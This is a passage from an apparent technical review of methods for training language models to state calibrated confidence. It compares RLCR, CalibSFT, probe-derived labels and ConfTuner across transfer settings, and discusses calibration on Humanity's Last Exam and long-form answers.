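Damani and colleagues first suspected that the model had forgotten other subjects. When they read its responses, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Part of the apparent improvement in confidence may therefore have come from these mistakes, because an unrelated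 number is easy to recognise as a wrong answer to a trivia question.

### Three explanations for the transfer

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why calibration generalises better with RLCR than with the alternatives. Writing about its uncertainty may help the model reflect. The model's accuracy keeps improving during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may make the learning more robust. Because the same network produces and judges its own answers, the judgment can use the internal features that produced the answer.

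A SimpleQA question illustrates the first idea. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name, then wrote that this person was not well known in oceanography and stated a confidence of 25%. The RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

To measure how much the analysis matters, the researchers told the RLCR model to skip it at test time and the RLVR model to write one.

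| Model trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA: ECE | Six new sets: ECE | Brier score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 179 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 221 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 142 |

On the new sets, the full method improves on RLVR by 0.25. Writing an analysis accounts for only 0.05 to 0.07 of this, depending on which model writes it, so most of the improvement comes from training with the reward. However, the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model that never wrote one would have learned the same thing.

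The comparison with the classifier suggests a larger role for the analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE of 0.26 is slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24, and their Brier scores are almost equal (0.26 and 0.27). This counts somewhat against the idea of shared features, because a model that skips the analysis still answers and judges with one network, yet its probabilities are no better than those of a separate classifier that reads only the finished solution. The ablation doesn't include AUROC, so the model may still rank answers better than the classifier does.

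The analysis in an RLCR response may only spell out what a large enough classifier can work out from the solution alone. Damani and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on RLCR responses, with the confidence number removed, and another on RLVR responses, which contain no analysis. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the two kinds performed similarly at 7 billion. This test used only HotpotQA questions, so the analysis might help more on an unfamiliar subject.

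The ablation can't test the idea about adapting to rising accuracy, because both RLCR rows come from the same training run. In a closer test, the researchers took the finished RLVR model and rewarded only its confidence, training the analysis and the confidence number so that the answers stayed intact. The resulting model's ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the new datasets, where RLCR's was 0.21. Its AUROC on the new datasets was only 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Joint training therefore seems to help mainly with ranking correct answers above wrong ones. But the RLVR model may simply have been a poor starting point, since it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer.

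Results from Wang and colleagues favour the simpler explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods, including ReDoubt, which trains confidence only after correctness training has finished. On eight test sets outside mathematics, ReDoubt had an ECE of 0.240 and an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.312 and 0.694 for RLCR. ReDoubt also uses a different reward, a capped logarithmic one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training confidence after correctness. But it shows that confidence training can transfer at least as well when accuracy is no longer rising.

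### From mathematics to code and back

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested how well RLCR transfers between mathematics and programming. They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 problems from one subject or the other, tested each version on both, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
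| Code | Code | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | Code | 50.2% | 0.228 | 0.792 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 |
| Code | Mathematics | 51.5% | 0.170 | 0.815 |

RLCR gave good calibration on code when the training was also on code. Training on mathematics instead tripled ECE on code, although AUROC barely changed. Calibration on mathematics was almost as good after training on code as after training on mathematics, even though accuracy was 17 points lower.

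Results on the individual test sets suggest that difficulty affected calibration more than subject did. On HumanEval+, a fairly easy programming set, the mathematics-trained model solved 86% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.054, better than the code-trained model's 0.111. On the three harder programming sets, the mathematics-trained model solved between 37% and 40%, and its ECE was between 0.27 and 0.31. On new mathematics problems from its own training source, its ECE was also 0.054, while the code-trained model, which had seen no mathematics during this training, had an ECE of 0.034. On three years of AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the mathematics-trained model's ECE was between 0.20 and 0.35.

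Fan and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to writing confidence as text. A written number varies from one sample to the next, and their models used only a handful of different values, so right and wrong answers often received the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves one special token for high confidence and another for low, and uses the probability of the high-confidence token relative to the other as the confidence. Training can then adjust this probability directly instead of waiting for a good number to be sampled. A user reading the text would not see this confidence, because it is computed from the token probabilities.

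CREDO was better calibrated than RLCR in every column, but it also lost calibration when trained on mathematics and tested on code, where its ECE was 0.138 instead of 0.064. Fan and colleagues replaced RLCR's written number with the average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On code, this raised the mathematics-trained model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.816 but left its ECE at 0.232. Sampling noise had therefore made the confidence ranking somewhat worse, but it hadn't caused the overconfidence.

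### An extra penalty on mistakes

Another response to overconfidence on new subjects is to change the reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence *c* in the answer and its confidence *r* in the reasoning behind it. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract one of two penalties, with weights *a* and *b*:

- if the answer is right, *a*(*c* − *r*)², which encourages the two numbers to agree;
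- if the answer is wrong, *b r*², which punishes confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

They trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six sets of general reasoning and factual questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.17 / 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 / 0.64 | 0.19 / 0.64 |

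Calibration improved for all three models, but ranking improved only for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones under either method.

The new reward also no longer guarantees that stating honest confidence earns the highest expected reward. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, with both weights set to 1, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Smaller weights reduce this bias but don't remove it. The reward therefore pushes the model toward underconfidence, which helps on subjects where it would otherwise be overconfident but should hurt on easy ones such as CommonsenseQA.

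An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion. With only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE on the new sets was 0.15 and AUROC was 0.53. With only the agreement term, ECE was 0.21 and AUROC was 0.55, about the same as for RLCR. In principle, the penalty alone shouldn't affect confidence in the answer, because it applies to a different number. It probably had an effect because a model that learns to write low values for one number also writes lower values for the other.

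### The confidence levels a model already uses

Wang and colleagues argue that the reward matters less than the confidence values a model states before training. They sampled responses to mathematics problems from three current open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three almost always stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model writes, so it can rarely reinforce a low one.

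Their proof makes this precise. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence levels, and writes level *i* with probability *π*ᵢ. The pressure that training puts on that level is

*π*ᵢ × (expected reward of level *i* − average expected reward)

For example, a model might state 95% confidence in 98 out of 100 responses and 30% in the other two, on questions it has a 30% chance of answering correctly. Stating 30% has a much better expected reward, but the pressure towards it is only 0.008. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the pressure would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong. With the eight responses per question that Wang and colleagues use, 30% would appear in at least one response for only about one question in seven.

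During training with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell, but so did AUROC, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. In eight responses to the same question, the models gave fewer than 5.3 different confidence levels on average. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder technical problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

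This bottleneck slows learning more than it prevents it. On the eight mathematics test sets, plain RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824, despite the fall during training. The strength of the bottleneck may also depend on the model. Damani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B used the whole confidence range after RLCR. On Qwen3-8B, which started with a narrow range, RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.34 to 0.23.

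The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training problem and grade them.
2. Give each response the target described earlier, halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's own grade.
3. Choose the same number of responses for each target from 0% to 100%. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
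4. Train the confidence number on all the chosen responses, but the reasoning and answer only on the correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering factual questions, reading comprehension and general reasoning. The next table gives the averages on the second group for five reinforcement learning methods.

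| Method | ECE alone | ECE after CalibSFT | AUROC alone | AUROC after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

The five methods reward confidence in different ways. DCPO, for instance, gives the reasoning a correctness reward and the confidence a separate one, whereas RLCR adds the two together. On new subjects, the methods' ECEs ranged from 0.240 to 0.480 when training started from the ordinary model, but from 0.173 to 0.189 when it followed the same supervised stage. The starting distribution therefore mattered far more for calibration than the choice of reward. The reward still affected ranking, where C3RL stayed well behind.

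By itself, the supervised stage cut the untrained model's ECE on these eight sets from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC above 0.71 for four of the five methods, but C3RL reached only 0.630, below the untrained model. The combination was still far too confident on obscure facts. On PopQA, where the model answered 21% of the questions correctly, adding the supervised stage lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.479 to 0.322, while AUROC stayed at about 0.77.

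Always writing 50% as the confidence gives a rough baseline for comparing these studies. This baseline's ECE can be calculated from the accuracy on each test set, and its Brier score is always 0.25.

| RLCR experiment | RLCR: ECE | Always 50%: ECE | RLCR: Brier score | RLCR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA to six sets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics to five sets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
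| Mathematics to code (Fan and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Code to mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics to eight sets (Wang and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The same, after CalibSFT (Wang and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

Only training on code gave a clearly better ECE than always writing 50%, so a user who takes the percentages literally would often have been no worse off with that constant. RLCR is still the better choice in every row for a user who needs to know which answers to check.

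CalibSFT also needs a lot of grading. Wang and colleagues graded about 1.8 million responses to build a training set of 34,900, which is practical only where a program can check the answers. That helps explain why these experiments train mostly on mathematics and code. Each run also used a single source of questions. Damani and colleagues suggest more varied training data to improve calibration on new subjects. The obvious next experiment is to run RLCR on several subjects with very different base rates, so that no single level of confidence earns a high reward on all of them.

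## Harder and more obscure questions

RLCR did worst on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. But difficulty wasn't the only thing that changed, because the HotpotQA training questions came with paragraphs and SimpleQA has none. Xi and colleagues came closer to changing difficulty alone, since their models answered all the questions from memory. They trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, to state confidence on TriviaQA, then tested them on three other sets of short factual questions. EntityQuestions covers particular people, places and works, NQ-open consists of questions people typed into Google, and the third set is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

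The method starts with a probe, which takes Qwen3-14B's activations after its written reasoning, at the last token before the answer begins. If *h* is this list of 5,120 numbers, the probe computes

*P*(right) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are fitted weights and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Xi and colleagues fitted the probe to about 10,000 graded TriviaQA answers and used only TriviaQA to choose the layer. The table compares it with the confidence that Qwen3-14B wrote before any confidence training.

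| Test | Accuracy | Written confidence: ECE | AUROC | Probe: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.705 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.812 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.075 | 0.704 |

Accuracy was 46 points lower on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA, but the probe's estimates stayed almost exactly right. For the probe, the change was therefore close to covariate shift. Low scores became more common, but answers with a given score still had nearly the same chance of being right. Under pure label shift, an estimate of 80% would have needed correcting to about 35%.

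The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Xi and colleagues also measured how well it ranked attempts at the same question, using questions that Qwen3-14B got right in some attempts and wrong in others. Its AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA and only 0.561 on SimpleQA. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts gave 77.8% accuracy on TriviaQA, barely better than the 77.1% from taking the most common answer.

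### Writing the probe's scores into the training text

A user who sees only text can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues used it to produce training data:

1. Qwen3-14B answered 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times each, writing its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe scored every response.
3. A script replaced the confidence after the answer with the probe's score, rounded to a whole percentage. It made the same change to any confidence number in the reasoning.
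4. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated how well the wording fitted the new number. A response with "definitely true" next to 35% would fail. Xi and colleagues kept at most one response per question, and only if it got the top rating.
5. They fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses, giving the final confidence number three times the weight of other text.

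In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe, which uses the model's activations to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, gave a score of 66.5%, so the training text kept York but changed the confidence to 66%. The new confidence doesn't depend on how this particular answer was graded.

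Replacing the original confidence numbers with the probe's scores produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration. When Xi and colleagues repeated the training with the original numbers, average ECE on the three harder sets was 0.522, compared with 0.542 before training and 0.113 with the probe's scores.

### Comparing the methods

The next table gives results for Qwen3-14B. Its last three columns are averages over the three harder sets. Success-rate labels are the share of the model's own attempts at a question that were right, as in several earlier methods. The ConfTuner row comes from a single run, and the rows for the other trained models are averages of three runs.

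| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | Harder sets: ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, untrained | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| The same, with isotonic rescaling | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Success-rate labels | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe labels | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe labels, averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
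| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

On the harder sets, training on success-rate labels did little better than isotonic rescaling, the correction described earlier that transferred poorly from TriviaQA. Always writing 50% would have given an ECE of about 0.22 on these sets. The model trained on success rates was no better calibrated than that, and improved only on ranking. Training on probe labels halved the ECE.

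Labeling every response to a question with the average of that question's 20 probe scores worked slightly better still. The benefit was larger for Ministral-3-8B, whose ECE on the harder sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with individual scores and to 0.089 with averages. The probe is poor at distinguishing between attempts at the same question, so averaging probably removes differences that are mostly noise.

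The comparison with *ConfTuner* is much closer, with ConfTuner scoring slightly worse on ECE on the harder sets but better on AUROC and Brier score. ConfTuner also started from the chat version of Qwen3-14B, whereas the probe-label model started from the pretrained version. When Xi and colleagues used the chat version for both, the probe-label model did worse than ConfTuner on all three measures, with an ECE of 0.135, an AUROC of 0.774 and a Brier score of 0.154 on the harder sets. So there is no good evidence that probe labels transfer better than ConfTuner's simpler training, which needs one grade per question and no probe.

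Probe labels did keep the final confidence consistent with any confidence stated in the reasoning. About 22% of ConfTuner's responses stated a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with only 0.1% with probe labels. For example, one ConfTuner response gave a confidence of around 60% in its reasoning but 20 at the end.

This was probably a harder test than those in the *ConfTuner* paper, which trained on HotpotQA and tested mostly on easier questions. In that paper, Ministral-8B's ECE fell from 0.677 to 0.103 on HotpotQA and from an average of 0.380 to 0.210 on four other datasets. Its AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.739 on TriviaQA but stayed at chance on StrategyQA.

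Xi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. After 437 steps, Qwen3-14B's average confidence was still between 91% and 93%. They tuned these runs only lightly, but the result fits the argument by Wang and colleagues that training can't reward low confidence levels the model almost never writes.

SimpleQA remained a problem for every method. Training on probe labels cut ECE there from 0.661 to 0.113 and average confidence from about 73% to at most 19%. But the model answered only 7.6% of the questions correctly, so always writing 0% would have done better, with an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.076. The model's Brier score was 0.105. ConfTuner's was 0.068, also worse than the roughly 0.053 that always writing 0% would have given at its accuracy of 5.3%. The confidence numbers still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.671 for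 probe labels and 0.769 for ConfTuner. On questions this obscure, a general warning that the answers are nearly always wrong would be more accurate than either model's percentages.

### Why the less accurate labels worked better

Success rates are better estimates than probe scores. When Xi and colleagues checked both against new attempts at the same training questions, a success rate over ten attempts had a typical error of about 8 points, compared with 19 for the average of ten probe scores. It is surprising, then, that the model trained on success rates was worse calibrated than the one trained on probe scores.

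The two kinds of label rank the training responses differently and also differ in their values. For instance, 58% of questions had a success rate of at least 95%, while only 42% had an average probe score that high. To separate ranking from values, Xi and colleagues sorted the responses by one label and assigned them the other label's values in that order. For example, the response with the highest probe score would get the highest success rate, and so on.

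| Ranking from | Values from | TriviaQA: ECE | Harder sets: ECE | Harder sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Success rate | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Success rate | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Success rate | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Changing only the values halved ECE on TriviaQA but did not reduce it on the harder sets, much like rescaling confidence after training. Changing only the ranking reduced ECE on the harder sets from 0.228 to 0.145, about 70% of the full improvement.

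Xi and colleagues attribute this to what a model can learn from each kind of label. A probe score depends only on the model's activations, so a model with similar activations can learn to reproduce it on new questions. A success rate also reflects differences between questions that don't show up in the activations. Suppose two questions about obscure footballers produce nearly the same activations, but the model happens to get one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. The probe would score both at about 50%. Training on success rates would instead teach the model to state different confidence for each, which it can learn only by memorising the two questions.

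Some of the results support this account. On 1,000 training questions, average stated confidence had a correlation of 0.92 with the training labels for the model trained on probe labels, and 0.86 for the model trained on success rates. The difference was largest on the 104 questions with success rates below 5%, where stated confidence differed from the labels by an average of 14 points for the first model and 27 for the second. The evidence covers only Qwen3-14B, and the account assumes that the pretrained version, which was the one trained, has much the same activations as the chat version the probe was fitted to.

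The form of the training loss may matter as well. Ordinary supervised training treats a confidence number as text to reproduce. If similar questions carry labels of 90% and 10% equally often, the loss is lowest when the model writes each number half the time. Both numbers are then 40 points off, because the answers are right half the time whichever one it writes. *ConfTuner* uses a different loss:

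loss = Σ *q*ᵢ × (grade − *i*/100)²

where *q*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*% and the grade is 1 or 0. For the two footballer questions, this loss is lowest when the model always writes 50%. That could explain why ConfTuner transferred well even though a single right-or-wrong grade is a much noisier label than a success rate.

Results on the harder sets fit this explanation. The models were almost never right on 1,668 of the 3,000 questions, and these questions accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the first and third rows of the table. The model trained on success rates gave an average confidence of 29% on them. If it had written 29% every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.09, but its actual score was 0.219. Its confidence must therefore have had a standard deviation of about 37 points, so it often gave very high confidence to answers that had almost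 no chance of being right. With ordinary probe labels, the average was 22% and the standard deviation about 26 points.

### Multiple-choice questions

Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions, where a model can be right by luck. They trained Qwen3-14B on 10,235 questions from 40 knowledge subjects in MMLU, then tested it on new MMLU questions and on 1,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro.

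| Confidence | MMLU: ECE | AUROC | MMLU-Pro: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, untrained | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.127 | 0.697 |
| Success-rate labels | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.773 |
| Probe labels | 0.023 | 0.854 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Training on probe labels gave good calibration and ranking on both sets, while training on success-rate labels left calibration slightly worse than no training. But accuracy was 84% on MMLU and 81% on the selected MMLU-Pro questions, so the MMLU-Pro questions were only slightly harder. The result is much stronger evidence of transfer to a longer list of options than to hard questions.

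Stated confidence varied between repeated answers on these questions too. When the model trained on success rates answered the same question repeatedly, with the options in the same order, its confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 9 points for the model trained on probe labels. Reordering the options also changed the probe-label model's confidence about half as much as it changed the other model's.

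Neither kind of label helped with the mistakes, described earlier, that a model repeats in every option order. On 83 test questions that the trained models almost never got right, the model trained on probe labels stated an average confidence of 71%. Its labels were part of the cause, since the probe's score also averaged 71% on training questions that the model never answered correctly. But the model trained on success-rate labels still averaged 68% on the 83 test questions, even though its labels for such training questions were at or near zero. That model had the right labels in training, so it must have lacked a signal for recognising a new misconception.

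This kind of mistake was less of a problem on the open factual questions, where the same method gave an average confidence of 22% on questions the model almost never got right. When a model has to recall an obscure name, it may find no convincing candidate, which can lower its confidence. A multiple-choice question always supplies a few plausible candidates. The hearsay question is similar, because both "yes" and "no" will usually sound reasonable to a model that has misunderstood the rule.

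### From facts to mathematics

The activations that mark a right answer seem to differ between kinds of task. On MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe ranked Qwen3-14B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. The model was right 94% of the time, so little of that error could be overconfidence, and the probe's average estimate can't have been above about 66%. Something about mathematics lowered the probe's scores for both right and wrong answers.

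The model trained to write the probe's scores did better than the probe itself. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 on MATH-500, compared with 0.718 for a model trained the same way on the original confidence numbers. This AUROC is evidence that the training transferred from trivia to mathematics. Its low ECE of 0.053 is weak evidence, because the model answered 90% of the problems correctly and models often write a confidence of about 90% anyway.

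Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between kinds of task more directly, though only for confidence estimators. Kale wanted to predict, before a model starts answering, whether it will be right. Kale first trained a probe on activations recorded after the answer, when more information is available, and then trained a second estimator to predict the probe's output from activations recorded before the answer. The experiments used five open models and nine datasets, divided into factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

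The table compares this method with a probe that is trained directly on grades and also uses activations from before the answer. The figures are average ECE with 500 training examples.

| Tested on | Trained on grades | Trained on the later probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Another dataset of the same kind | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| A different kind of task | 0.601 | 0.561 |

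The new method helped all five models when the kind of task stayed the same. When the kind of task changed, it did better than the other method with 500 examples, worse with 400 (0.621 against 0.582), and better again with 100. More examples did not steadily improve either method, so too little data is unlikely to be the main problem.

All these estimators were poorly calibrated. Kale selected questions so that between 35% and 65% of a model's answers were right. Always estimating 50% would therefore have given an ECE of at most 0.15, better than any entry in the table. To reach 0.6 on such balanced sets, an estimator has to be far off for almost every group of answers. A likely cause, which the MATH-500 results also suggest, is that moving from facts to mathematics shifts the activations as a whole, and a linear estimator converts that shift into a large error in one direction. Kale doesn't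 report AUROC for these transfers, so the estimators may have ranked answers better than their calibration suggests.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

An internal signal of correctness that transfers well helps only if the model uses it when writing its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* examined this step in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On held-out questions, one linear probe explained 55% of the variation in how often Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly over 50 attempts. Another explained 85% of the variation in the confidence the model wrote when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

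The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to a right angle, so the paper also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with 79° for random sets.

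If a model computes its stated confidence largely separately from its chance of being right, confidence fine-tuning has to connect the two. Training on trivia would connect stated confidence to the signs of error that occur in trivia, and a legal question may involve different ones. This is a plausible explanation for partial transfer, but nobody has tested it by measuring the model's internal directions for stated confidence and chance of being right before and after confidence fine-tuning.

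The part of the model that expresses confidence does seem to be general. The same paper computed the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence on mathematics problems, then added or subtracted it while the model rated other questions. On MMLU, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence to anywhere between 4% and 76%. In a further mathematics experiment, the paper used an accuracy probe to set the size of the adjustment for each question, which cut Llama's calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points and Mistral-7B's from 35.1 to 3.3. The adjustment works across subjects, but Kale's results suggest that such a probe would need refitting for a different kind of task.

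Stated confidence can still contain information about accuracy when the directions are separate. Qwen3-14B's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 on TriviaQA before any training. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence as soon as it finishes an answer. They copied activations from the position just after the answer in a low-confidence response to the same position in a high-confidence one. Gemma then stated lower confidence in the second response, although its question and answer were unchanged.

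The activations at that position also predicted stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's words did. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just how easily it produced the words. Without confidence fine-tuning, Gemma's confidence on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. This suggests that models can usually assess their own answers to some extent before fine-tuning, even if that assessment misses much of what an accuracy probe can find. The two papers may disagree partly because one asked for confidence before the model solved the problem and the other asked after it answered.

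### Released models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard for it and reports a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This measure is like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. This gives more weight to large gaps, so the result is never smaller than ECE computed on the same groups of answers.

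Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the leaderboard's figures from 1 May 2026. Developers have since released more models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the constant confidence that would produce the same error at the same accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
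| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

All eight models were badly overconfident. GPT-5.4 Pro had less than half the calibration error of Nova Pro, but a model that stated 82% to 84% confidence in every answer could have produced either result. The whole difference could therefore come from GPT-5.4 Pro's higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy but a larger calibration error than GPT-5.4 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, so the models must also differ in how they state confidence. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would help show whether any of the models can identify its own mistakes.

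A model can also improve its calibration score by stating lower confidence, without getting better at judging which of its answers are right. In an analysis of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Scale AI found a calibration error of 34% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini. The error for o3 was not significantly better than the 36% of a random baseline. It was lower than the other models' errors because o3 spread its stated confidence more evenly between 0% and 100%, which lowered its average confidence.

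Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the answer key. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025, after an investigation, that about 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked confidently wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding and has since started a regularly updated version of the benchmark.

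These figures can't isolate the effect of confidence fine-tuning because the models also differ in size, pretraining and every later stage of training. The leaderboard doesn't record which models had confidence training, or on what questions. Measuring the effect would require testing the same model on the exam with and without confidence training, and reporting accuracy and ranking alongside the calibration error.

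## Long answers, conversations and agent tasks

Almost every test so far attached one confidence number to one answer that a grader could mark right or wrong. But a lawyer who asks for a paragraph on the hearsay rule gets perhaps a dozen statements, and "Confidence: 80%" at the end could mean either that the whole paragraph has an 80% chance of containing no mistakes or that about 80% of its statements are true. If each of twelve statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, then on average 95% of them will be true, but the chance that all twelve are true is only 0.95¹² = 54%. Researchers who study long answers therefore usually ask for confidence in each claim or sentence.

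### Confidence inside a paragraph

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration by what a reader would conclude. The model writes a paragraph that includes statements of confidence such as "I estimate a 70% likelihood". A reader then uses the paragraph to answer a related question and gives a probability for each possible answer. The paragraph is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. In most of the tests, the reader is another language model that is told to ignore its own knowledge.

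The training used TriviaQA questions, but the model never gave short answers:

1. A language model rewrote each question as a request for a paragraph.
2. Llama 2 7B wrote several paragraphs per request. Another model merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the paragraphs made each claim.
3. Llama 2 7B learned to write the merged paragraphs directly.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded paragraphs that led a simulated reader to give the correct answer a high probability.

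Band and colleagues then tested the model on Jeopardy questions, science exam questions (SciQ), expert-written biomedical questions (BioASQ) and short biographies of 500 people. For the biographies, they scored every factual claim against Wikipedia. The table compares the model with one trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone. The last column gives the ECE from always stating 65% confidence, which is roughly the confidence-trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

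| Test | Accuracy | ECE, trained for accuracy only | ECE, trained for confidence | ECE, always 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 | 0.00 |
| Jeopardy | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 | 0.08 |
| BioASQ | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 | 0.26 |
| Biographies | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 | 0.18 |

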